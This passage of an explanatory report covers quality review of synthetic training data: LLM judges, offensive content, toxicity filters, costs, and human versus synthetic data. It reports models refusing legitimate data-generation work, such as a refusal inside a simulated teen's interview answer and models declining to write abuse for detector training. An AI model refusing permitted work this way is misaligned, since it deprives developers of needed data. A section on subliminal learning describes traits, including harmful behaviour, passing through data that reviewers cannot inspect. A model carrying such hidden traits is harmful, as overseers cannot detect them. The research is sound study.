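The last two samples are tiny, but *PADMÉ* offers little evidence that the second judge's rejections were related to whether the labels were valid. People reading those rejections would have learned little more than from a random sample.

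Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real defects. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and at first counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the planted claim. When people read 25 of these cases, they found a different, real error in 22 and no clear false alarms. Developers should therefore read some of the flagged examples before they make a judge more lenient.

### Testing the judge before relying on it

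Brunello and colleagues advise using a small set of trusted examples to check that the judge rarely flags correct ones, and repeating the check for every new dataset or model. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe free software from the research organisation RAND that helps with such tests. It rewrites some answers in ways that should change the judge's verdict, and others in ways that shouldn't, such as paraphrasing them or adding blank lines. None of the four judges they tried was reliable on all four sets of tasks. On three of the sets, the judges did worst when only the layout had changed. Most of the tests used only ten examples, so the results give a reason to test one's own judge but shouldn't be used to rank the models.

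As a first test, the developers can run the judge on the 50 defects they already planted for the reviewers. If it flags 30, its estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–72%. The developers should measure recall separately for each important kind of defect, as with human reviewers.

To estimate the judge's false-alarm rate, they can use the 193 exchanges that both reviewers passed in the earlier sample. If the judge flags 15 of these, the rate is about 8%, with an interval of 5–12%. Reviewers should then expect to read between 2,300 and 6,000 good exchanges along with the defective ones. Someone should read those 15 before relying on this rate, in case a few contain defects that both reviewers missed.

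## Finding offensive and socially inappropriate content

Whether a remark to a 78-year-old customer is patronising depends on who reads it and in what setting, and sensible people disagree about it. An LLM judge that has a shop's refund policy can check whether a reply breaks it, but there is no document that would let it decide whether a remark is patronising. Such remarks are also so rare in most synthetic data that a reviewer who reads 300 random samples can easily miss them.

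### When reviewers disagree for good reasons

Even experts tend to agree less on these questions. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated answers to patients in Nigeria and agreed less about safety (kappa 0.44–0.50) than about the answers' other qualities. The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how many warnings they expect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people who tend to think badly of themselves marked more messages as harmful.

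Some researchers deliberately collect disagreement between raters. *SimBench* (2025) describes a dataset of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. 173 raters from the United States and India judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe. In one conversation, the chatbot ends a friendly exchange with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though," which one reader might find considerate and another manipulative. Each question has about 72 answers, enough to show whether 5% or 50% of raters object and whether the objections come mainly from one country or age group.

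With only two or three readers, the rule for combining their verdicts matters a great deal. Suppose a fifth of older customers would find a certain reply patronising, and three randomly chosen older customers read it. At least one will object about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), but two or more will object only about 10% of the time, so majority voting would keep about nine in ten such replies. Since a new exchange costs one cent, the shop can afford to discard a reply if even one of these readers objects.

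### How often synthetic text is inappropriate

The best-known figures for synthetic dialogue come from automatic filters. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, had GPT-3.5 write 2.2 million everyday conversations in English. One classifier removed 4.3% for situations that seemed to need intervention, usually crimes or emergencies. Another removed about 1% for violence, hate or sexual content. These figures measure how much the classifiers flagged, not how much was inappropriate. The 4.3% could include a conversation in which someone calmly phones for an ambulance.

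Real users are much ruder than invented ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that filtering removed 1.54 million conversations as toxic from WildChat-4.8M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept 3.20 million. About a third were therefore toxic by that standard. The definitions differ, but a gap this large suggests another risk for the shop. If its synthetic customers are all polite, its model will have no examples of how to answer angry ones.

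Clinicians have counted unsafe or inappropriate text more directly in chatbot answers. These answers aren't training data, but the counts show how much the definition of "unsafe" or "inappropriate" matters. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* tested a model that answered questions about simulated patients. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* covers answers for parents of children with a bleeding disorder, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of a tool that advises clinicians.

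| Source and text | What counted | Who judged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues; everyday dialogues | Situation needing intervention | Classifier | 4.3% | Not a sample |
| The same | Violence, hate or sexual content | Classifier | About 1% | Not a sample |
| *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*; 547 answers | Inappropriate answer | Investigators | 0.7% | 0.3–1.9% |
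| *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*; 120 answers | Unsafe content, by majority | Expert reviewers | 1.7% | 0.2–5.9% |
| *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*; 1,000 outputs | At least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | Expert panel | 4.2% | 3.1–5.6% |

All four inappropriate answers about the simulated patients were refusals to give information that the model had, such as a patient's height and weight, and none was offensive. Individual reviewers flagged the parents' answers as unsafe six times, but a majority flagged only two answers. The 1,000 outputs in primary care all came from cases where the tool had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes, so the 4.2% may not apply to its ordinary advice.

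There is less evidence about training data itself. Liu's reviewers discarded offensive sentence pairs, but the overall discard rate of 9% also includes pairs that were merely poor. For *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) had a model write 760 therapy sessions and asked four licensed clinicians to compare 100 of them with similar sessions from three older datasets. The clinicians ranked the new sessions highest for safety, among other qualities, with good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70). But the ranking doesn't show how many sessions contained unsafe remarks, since even the safest of four may contain one.

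Figures on cultural fit are even harder to find. Baiamonte and colleagues repeated Kim's method in French, German, Italian and Spanish, using a model that filtered out profanity and replaced American names with local ones. Two reviewers per language then read 50 dialogues and rated between 95% and 100% of them positively, but they rated overall quality and did not score cultural fit separately. Even the perfect score in French is compatible with a defect rate of up to 7%. Changing names is also easier than adapting the content, and a story about an American school prom doesn't become Italian when the students have Italian names.

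### Answers that no teenager would give

A reply can be polite and safe but still wrong for its purpose. In *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents*, Jarvers, Ecker and colleagues (2024) recorded diagnostic interviews about depression with 53 young people in Germany, then had GPT-3.5 write thousands more answers to train a classifier to recognise signs of depression. The prompt contained ten real answers and told the model to imagine being a child or teenager who felt either well or unwell.

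Someone checked 100 of the generated answers for malformed language, a poor fit with the question and departures from the topic. Jarvers and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 5% of the answers had any one of these faults. For a sample of 100, that conclusion requires the checker to have found no example of the fault. A single example would raise the limit to about 6.5%. The researchers don't give the counts, and they describe several unacceptable answers:

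- In reply to one question, the model praised it as "very sensitive and empathetic", as though it were assessing the interviewer.
- When the interviewer asked about thoughts of a way to commit suicide, the model refused to discuss the subject and recommended professional help.
- A supposedly healthy teenager told of a difficult time in which a friend had them committed.

The refusal would be defensible from a chatbot talking to a person in distress, but it is useless as a teenager's answer. It also replaces the kind of answer that the classifier most needs to recognise. A toxicity filter would pass the refusal because it contains nothing toxic.

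### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Lists of banned words remove harmless text along with harmful text. The filter in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) dropped every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri. These are video game characters, and the researchers filtered out their names to exclude the output of one prolific user. That is a reasonable shortcut in a collection of millions, but a shop that used the same list would drop every conversation that mentioned a customer called Monika.

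Profanity lists miss most abuse that avoids rude words. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to train better detectors of subtle abuse. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half benign. Of these statements, 98.2% contained no word from a profanity list. Even among those written in response to toxic prompts, at least 93.9% of the statements about each group contained no listed word.

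Classifiers use more than single words, but they also flag harmless text and miss offensive text. Much of their training data mentions minority groups mostly in abusive text, so they learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. Hartvigsen and colleagues show that existing classifiers flagged "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" but did not flag a claim that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment".

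False alarms of this kind are more common in examples about some groups of people than others. If a classifier flags the word "deaf", the shop loses examples of deaf customers asking whether a kitchen timer has a flashing light. The batch looks cleaner, but the model learns less about serving the people the filter was supposed to protect.

LLM judges have their own biases. Kath and colleagues report that two older models trained to follow instructions, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, tended to miss abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 tended to flag text that wasn't abusive. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts, so rewording the prompt may not correct the bias.

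A filter also needs to check the whole conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) contains dialogues that become harmful only in context, and it includes a dialogue only if each turn passed OpenAI's safety filter when shown alone. The shop can test its own filter by pairing 50 patronising replies to customers who mention their age with 50 courteous replies to the same customers. The filter is reacting to age if it flags both replies in most pairs, and missing the patronising tone if it passes both.

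### A rule that reviewers can apply

A usable rule for inappropriate content specifies the audience, the setting and the levels of severity, and gives examples of what is acceptable and what is not.

The setting can make ordinary behaviour inappropriate. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes eight categories that licensed clinicians agreed on for conversations with an AI therapist. Four concern the therapist: responding badly to thoughts of self-harm, responding badly to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and making rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks. The user categories include asking for general facts, which would be normal with most chatbots but isn't what this tool is for.

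Reviewers can answer narrow questions more easily than broad ones because they don't first have to decide what "appropriate" means. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) uses a yes-or-no question for each situation. For example, if a client claims to be dead, the question is whether the reply tells them they are likely alive.

Reviewers need to know whether to judge what a writer intended or how a reader would take it. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked about the two separately, because a well-meant sentence can still demean people, and also asked about positive stereotypes. For example, an agent who suggests finding a grandchild to explain the manual means to be helpful, so reviewers who judged only intent would approve the remark.

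For the shop, the rule might read like this:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Audience | Adults of any age, including people who know little about kitchen equipment |
| Setting | A shop's written reply to a customer with a problem. Judge only the agent's words; customers may be rude. |
| Question | Does the reply assume that the customer is less capable because of their age, sex, nationality or disability? |
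| Severity | Edit an over-familiar word such as "dear". Discard a reply that makes such an assumption. Report an insult or threat at once, because the prompt may be at fault. |
| Passes | The customer can't read the small print, and the agent offers a manual in large print. |
| Fails | The customer mentions only being 78, and the agent makes the same offer. |

The last two rows contain the same offer, so no list of words could separate them. Reviewers can first practise on examples that already have verdicts. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), annotators who rated conversations with simulated users in distress had a reference card about delusions and took a comprehension test of this kind.

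### Data that is meant to contain abuse

A model that detects abuse has to train on examples of abuse, so the defects in its training data are different. They include harmless sentences labelled as hateful and insults that the generator has toned down.

Hartvigsen's team labelled a statement as toxic if its prompt asked for toxic text. To check the results, they had three people rate each of 792 of the statements from 1 to 5 for harm, once as if a person had written it and once as if an AI had. They used the higher of the two scores and counted anything above 3 as harmful. By this standard, 30.2% of the statements were harmful and 4% were ambiguous. All three raters agreed on 55% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.46.

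A separate test of 125 prompts compared the labels with human judgments. With ordinary generation, people judged the statement toxic for 42 of the 62 toxic prompts and benign for 60 of the 63 benign ones. At that rate, about a third of the "toxic" labels are wrong (95% confidence interval 22–45%), though some of these statements may have been ambiguous rather than benign. When the researchers also steered GPT-3 to fool a toxicity classifier, people judged the statement toxic for only 25 of the 62 toxic prompts.

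The abstract's figure of 94.5% is the share of statements judged toxic that people also considered hate speech, not the accuracy of the labels. Even so, training on the data improved a classifier called HateBERT on three sets of human-written text. On one set, the chance that it scored a random abusive text above a random harmless one rose from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 66%.

Newer generators are often less likely to write abuse. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which models explained why a text was toxic, to provide extra training material for a detector. The models frequently left out the offensive expressions, which the detector had to learn. The experimenters changed the prompts and compared the output with human-written explanations. Kath and colleagues also cite research in which some models refused to produce certain kinds of abuse at all, leaving gaps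 in the data.

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared people and models at a related task, editing sentences to train classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. An editor changes as few words as possible to make a sexist sentence acceptable, and the classifier learns from the original and the edit which words made it sexist. The hate speech edits also turned non-hateful sentences into hateful ones. ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice made the automatic edits. Two of the researchers labelled 100 sexism edits and 100 hate speech edits from each program without seeing the originals.

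| Edits that failed to change the label | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| All three programs | 57% | 70% |
| ChatGPT alone | 14% | 42% |

Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are "more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is no less sexist. Classifiers trained on the human edits did best on hate speech from new sources, while a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because earlier projects had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, but nobody had checked the automatic edits before training. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from the checking rather than the writing.

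Checking can also show which kinds of abuse the generator failed to produce. For *YouthSafe* (2025), three experts read 1,720 excerpts from synthetic conversations meant to cover 91 types of risk to young people. The researchers removed every conversation in which no excerpt matched its intended risk. The remaining 8,450 excerpts covered only 78 of the 91 types, so a detector trained on them would have no synthetic examples of the other 13.

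### Protecting the people who read it

Regularly reading abusive content can harm reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. The settlement doesn't prove that the work caused the disorder, and the moderators also saw pictures and videos, so the case is only indirect evidence of the risk to people who review synthetic data.

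Knowing that a machine wrote a text may do little to reduce the harm it causes. For 90.5% of Hartvigsen's machine-generated statements, most raters thought a human had written them. Raters also gave similar harm scores whether they imagined the writer was a human or an AI.

Reviewers should at least know what they are agreeing to. The annotators in *Lost in Delusion* accepted the task after a written briefing, and a researcher with doctoral training in clinical psychology had checked the invented users for risk before a model wrote any conversations. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the annotators came to less harm.

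Reviewers' exposure also depends on how the developers divide the work. Hartvigsen's 792 statements needed 2,376 readings, or about 15 per person if divided equally among the pool of 156 raters. In *YouthSafe*, each of the three experts read all 1,720 excerpts. Spreading the work protects individuals but requires more people with the right knowledge. Having two people read every text doubles the total exposure, so a team might reserve second readings for borderline cases. It might also let reviewers skip a text or stop without losing pay.

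### Traits that reading can't reveal

A model can pass on a trait through text in which even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to flag. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the original experiment, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a "teacher" model passed a love of owls to a "student" model through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

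1. The teacher receives an instruction to love a particular animal.
2. It continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. In experiments of this kind the filter removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).
4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
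5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that student models of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teacher models with broadly harmful behaviour passed it on too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased statements about subjects such as microscopes and software. An LLM judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed anything related to the teacher's favorite animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The rise was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically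 significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A second LLM judge rejected only about 2% of the ordinary paraphrases that the first had accepted, and the researchers found no systematic change of meaning in their own inspection. Among the paraphrased insults that the second judge flagged, they found seven that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed, which was 0.3% of all the accepted insults. They still list the lack of human validation as a limitation.

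The signal that passes on a teacher model's preference can lie in the batch as a whole, so a reviewer who reads one number sequence at a time sees only random numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random sequences passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own in small Pythia models, and 5–36% as much in OLMo models.

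The original researchers attributed the effect to a shared starting point. If the teacher and student begin with the same internal numbers, training the student to imitate the teacher's output also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Their attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed. Tang's team has since found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang's team compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

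| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often occurred after the student had been trained for so long that its language ability got worse.

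Researchers still disagree about how easily the effect occurs in practice. Nief's team found it only with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, but Tang and colleagues observed it after training all of a Pythia model. Nief's team also found that the effect depends on the wording around a question. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same background instruction as the training, but in only 13% when the instruction was missing. A developer who tests a model under different conditions from its training could therefore miss a trait.

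Automatic inspection has the same limits as human reading. The training data in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) passed both a word filter and a GPT-4.1 judge, yet in one task it transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly and a preference for giraffes not at all. The paper also reports a method that detects and prevents such transfer without harming the model's performance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones, so a test for a single suspected trait is too narrow.

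The shop can reduce the risk by using a generator from a different family than the model it trains. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The trained model needs the same tests, because Tang's team found that teacher models with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts of those preferences. The shop would therefore put the same questions from older customers to the generator, its own model before training and the finished model, and compare the replies.

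## What review costs and when it pays

The shop can choose among reviews that cost from $180 to $30,000. The most expensive one removes twice as many defects as a review of the examples the judge flagged, which costs about $1,550. Whether either is worth the money depends on how much it improves the trained model, which few experiments have measured.

### Adding up the bill

The total cost of a reviewed batch is

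cost = N(g + j) + m·k·t·w + d·a + T.

*N* is the number of examples, *g* the price of generating one, and *j* the price of checking one automatically. People read *m* of the examples, with *k* readers for each, at *t* hours per reading and an hourly wage of *w*. Settling each of *d* disputes costs *a*, and *T* is the cost of training and the pilot round. If two people read each of the shop's 50,000 exchanges, at one minute per reading and $18 an hour, the reading costs 50,000 × 2 × 1/60 × $18 = $30,000. Training four reviewers for eight hours each adds $576.

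Discarded examples raise the cost of the ones that remain. Under the strict rule, two readers reject about 950 good exchanges. Each replacement costs 61 cents, one cent to generate and 60 cents for two people to read, so replacing them all costs about $580. Sending the 1,550 disputes to an expert would save those exchanges, but it is cheaper than replacing them only if the expert charges less than about 37 cents per dispute.

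Discarding an unusable example costs much less before human review than after it. In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, Kamath and Vajjala (2025) could use 97% of the examples they requested from GPT-4 but only 11.7% of those from a smaller model, Aya Expanse. If each attempt cost one cent, a usable example from Aya Expanse would cost about 8.5 cents, still far less than paying someone to read it.

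Automatic checks are also cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge compared each of 105,882 pairs of answers 32 times. This cost $1,052.67 at commercial prices, or about 0.03 cents per verdict. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, or about 0.11 cents each. At these rates, one verdict on each of the shop's exchanges would cost between $16 and $54. The calculations below use $54.

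The price of human work is harder to determine. Hakimi and colleagues paid their six annotators £9 an hour, and the platform's fee added a third to the wage bill. A similar fee would raise the shop's price per reading from 30 to 40 cents. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that annotators from a professional vendor earned $25 an hour. Unpaid work can make a review look cheaper than it was. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) reports 455 hours of human checking for about $2,500, but some of the checkers were volunteers. At the shop's wage, those hours would have cost $8,190. The project spent about $3,200 on language model calls, more than it paid people.

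Medical and legal examples need more expensive reviewers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for evaluating medical advice. Few projects publish what they paid doctors or lawyers, so the figures here are illustrative. If an expert charged $120 an hour and needed five minutes per example, one reading would cost $10. Reading 5,000 flagged examples once would cost $50,000, and reading 50,000 twice would cost $1 million.

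### What each design buys

The table compares the shop's options. It assumes, as before, that each reader catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 1% of good exchanges, and that the two readers make mistakes independently. The judge flags 5,000 exchanges, including 60% of the defective ones. The cost of review includes the judge but not training, and the cost per kept example also includes generation.

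| Who reads what | Cost of review | Defects removed | Cost per defect removed | Cost per kept example | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read a random 300 | $180 | 11 | $16.67 | 1.4 cents | 3.7% |
| One person reads the flagged 5,000 | $1,554 | 900 | $1.73 | 4.2 cents | 2.0% |
| Two people read the flagged 5,000 | $3,054 | 1,080 | $2.83 | 7.3 cents | 1.6% |
| One person reads everything | $15,000 | 1,500 | $10.00 | 32 cents | 0.78% |
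| One person reads everything, a second reads the flagged 5,000 | $16,554 | 1,680 | $9.85 | 36 cents | 0.41% |
| Two people read everything | $30,000 | 1,800 | $16.67 | 65 cents | 0.16% |

The developers review the 300 random exchanges to decide whether to accept the batch, and removing 11 defects is a side benefit. Reading the flagged exchanges once is by far the cheapest way to remove defects, at $1.67 per defect, not counting the cost of the judge.

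The ranking of the designs depends on the residual defect rate the developers can accept. If they can accept 4%, they need only the sample. At a limit of 2%, one reading of the flagged exchanges is just enough, provided the judge's recall is as high as they think. At 1%, that design fails however carefully people read, because the 750 defects the judge missed are about 1.5% of the batch. The cheapest design in the table that meets the 1% limit costs $15,000, almost ten times as much.

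If the limit on the defect rate is below 1%, a second reader is best used on the flagged exchanges. This lowers the rate to 0.41% for another $1,554, or $8.63 for each extra defect removed. Having the second reader also read the rest costs a further $13,446 and removes only 120 more defects, at $112 each. That makes sense only if the limit is near 0.2%, and even two full readings may not meet it if the readers tend to miss the same defects.

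A more sensitive judge could lower the residual defect rate from 2% to about 1%. Suppose the developers lower the judge's threshold so that it flags 15,000 exchanges and catches 93% of the defects. Reading those exchanges once would leave a residual rate of just under 1% and cost $4,554 including the judge, less than a third of the price of reading everything.

A better prompt may be even cheaper. About two thirds of the shop's defects are in its 10,000 refund exchanges, which cost $100 to regenerate. If a new prompt halved their defect rate, the batch would have about 625 fewer defects. Including $180 for two people to read a fresh sample of 300, the cost would be about 45 cents per defect avoided. The overall defect rate would then be 2.5%, so the shop might still need to read flagged exchanges.

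### Training with and without review

Even when review costs little per defect, it is worth paying for only if it improves the model. Few researchers have trained the same model on the same synthetic data with and without human review. The closest test is in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues, 2024), which used Italian dialogues. ChatGPT wrote or rewrote most of them, and the rest came from film scripts. Two editors deleted unusable dialogues and corrected the others, mainly by cutting repetition and excessive politeness.

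Occhipinti and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, an open model, on equal numbers of raw or edited dialogues. The raw set included some dialogues that the editors had deleted. People who had not seen the training data rated the trained models' conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model size (parameters) | Seems machine-written: raw data | Edited data | Understandable: raw data | Edited data |
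|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 4.24 | 4.14 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.04 | 3.89 | 3.43 | 3.38 |
| 12 billion | 4.08 | 3.93 | 3.45 | 3.49 |

Editing the training dialogues made the models sound slightly more natural but hardly changed how understandable they were. The researchers conclude that editing matters more for small models, but in their human ratings the smallest model gained least in naturalness. They based the conclusion on an automatic measure of how well each model predicted held-out dialogues. However, they tested models trained on raw data on raw dialogues and models trained on edited data on edited dialogues, which may simply be easier to predict. The edits were also mostly stylistic, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of removing false refund periods.

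The shop's figures help settle how much time editing saves, a question Yuan and colleagues left open. One person edited 39 dialogues an hour but wrote only 17 from scratch. At the shop's wage, an edited dialogue costs 46 cents and a new one costs $1.06.

The evidence is stronger for labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each preference pair, then trained a reward model to predict those choices. Labels were most likely to be wrong where the reward model's prediction differed from GPT-4o's choice or didn't clearly favour either answer. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's choices with human ones on some of those pairs and retrained the reward model. After several rounds, they used it to relabel the whole dataset. The human choices came from existing datasets, so the study involved no new human review.

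The table shows how often a language model trained on each set of labels beat the same model without preference training, according to a Claude judge.

| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels and relabelling | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

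Random correction helped much less than targeted correction for the same amount of human work. Part of the targeted method's advantage came from automatic relabelling, but this depended on the human choices. After five rounds, the reward model matched human judgments on 75.7% of chat pairs without those choices and 87.7% with them. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method beat the fully human labels because it left out doubtful pairs, and human labels contain mistakes too.

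Partial correction also helped in the classification experiments by Lin and colleagues, but the size of the gain depended on the training formula. The same corrected labels raised accuracy on questions about medical scans by less than one percentage point with the standard formula and by almost seven with a modified one. A team that sees no benefit from review may need to change its training as well.

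Automatic filtering gives mixed results. In *S³-R1* (2026), a model trained on unverified synthetic questions did worse than one trained on verified ones. But *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) reports that a verifier raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score only slightly, from 57.33 to 57.56. Strict filters can also do harm. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that accepting some programs that had failed a test improved the trained model by 2–4 percentage points, because the strict rule had discarded useful solutions. The shop's readers could make the same mistake if they rejected every reply that wasn't perfect.

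### Human or synthetic data for the same money

Instead of reviewing synthetic examples, developers could pay people to produce the data. Banerjee and colleagues compared human-made and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They estimated that a human-made pair costs $1.30. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, nearly all of it for the judge's 32 verdicts. For $1,000, developers could get 769 human-made pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

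The researchers trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They also tried a budget of $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, but only with human data. Each model first learned to imitate the better answers and then trained on the pairs. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

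Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and adding more then helped little or made results worse. On helpfulness, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so human data could have overtaken synthetic data anywhere in that range.

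On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% with 230 human pairs. It recovered only with about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800.

The source of the human data mattered too. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes did worse on helpfulness than models with no training, and restricting the data to serious question-and-answer forums didn't fix this. The best human source was HelpSteer3, whose annotators were given instructions for comparing answers.

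These results have several limits. An LLM judge measured quality, and the researchers checked it against only two people, both co-authors of the paper, on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them 66–78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The generator and all the trained models were small. The $1.30 is an estimate based on what another project paid its workers in 2022, but the broad result doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even at the shop's 30 cents a pair, 10,000 human pairs would cost $3,000, three times the largest synthetic budget.

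Banerjee and colleagues didn't test synthetic data that people had reviewed, which is the most important gap for the shop. An exchange that one person has read costs the shop 31 cents, so $1,000 would buy about 3,200. The researchers think the quality of their synthetic data limited performance more than its quantity did. If they are right, review is most likely to pay once adding unreviewed examples stops helping, but nobody has tested this by spending the same amount on reviewed and unreviewed data.

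Hakimi and colleagues also found that cheap labels produced better classifiers because there were more of them. Classifiers trained on 24,774 comments labelled by GPT-5.2 detected hostility to immigrants better than those trained on 3,800 comments labelled by people. They estimated that the GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth as much as the human labels, using an average of 8.3 cents per human-labelled comment. That average includes test comments, which three or six people labelled. Each training comment had only one human label, at about 4 cents, so the human labels cost closer to six times as much. The advantage also depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two narrow questions as the annotators instead of one broad question.

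### A small share of human examples

Developers can combine human and synthetic data. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, trained Llama-3-8B on fact-checking and question answering, replacing human examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5 while keeping the total number fixed. Performance fell only slightly when they replaced up to 90% of the human examples, but it fell a lot when they replaced the last 10%. In a closer analysis, which used 5,000 examples for most datasets, training sets with just 125 human examples reliably produced better results than purely synthetic ones.

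On the WANLI dataset, adding 200 human examples helped more than adding 17,000 synthetic ones. As described earlier, GPT-3 wrote WANLI's sentence pairs and people then reviewed them, so these "human" examples were really reviewed synthetic data. The result is therefore rare but weak evidence of how much review can help, because the 200 may have helped partly by resembling the test examples, which also came from WANLI.

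The paper's advice on prices states the ratio backwards. Human examples are the better buy when each costs less than roughly 70 to 85 times as much as a synthetic one. At Banerjee's helpfulness prices, the ratio is nearly 130, so 200 human examples would cost $260 and 17,000 synthetic ones about $170. WANLI paid 24 cents for two reviews of a pair, and at that price the 200 human examples would cost $48.

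Later tests disagree about how much a few human examples help:

- Kamath and Vajjala trained models to find names in text in 11 languages. As few as 100 hand-labelled examples could give better results than much larger synthetic sets.
- *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found little difference between human and synthetic examples up to about 100. Beyond that, human data kept improving the model while synthetic data levelled off.
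- In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), a classifier of students' answers did best with 20% human-coded data and 80% synthetic.
- *AirQA* (2025) reports that 400 human-made questions about research papers were worth about 1,000 automatic ones. But each took a person 20 minutes, against 20 seconds for the program.
- *MolmoWeb* (2026) found only limited and inconsistent gains from adding human demonstrations to synthetic ones when training a model to use websites.

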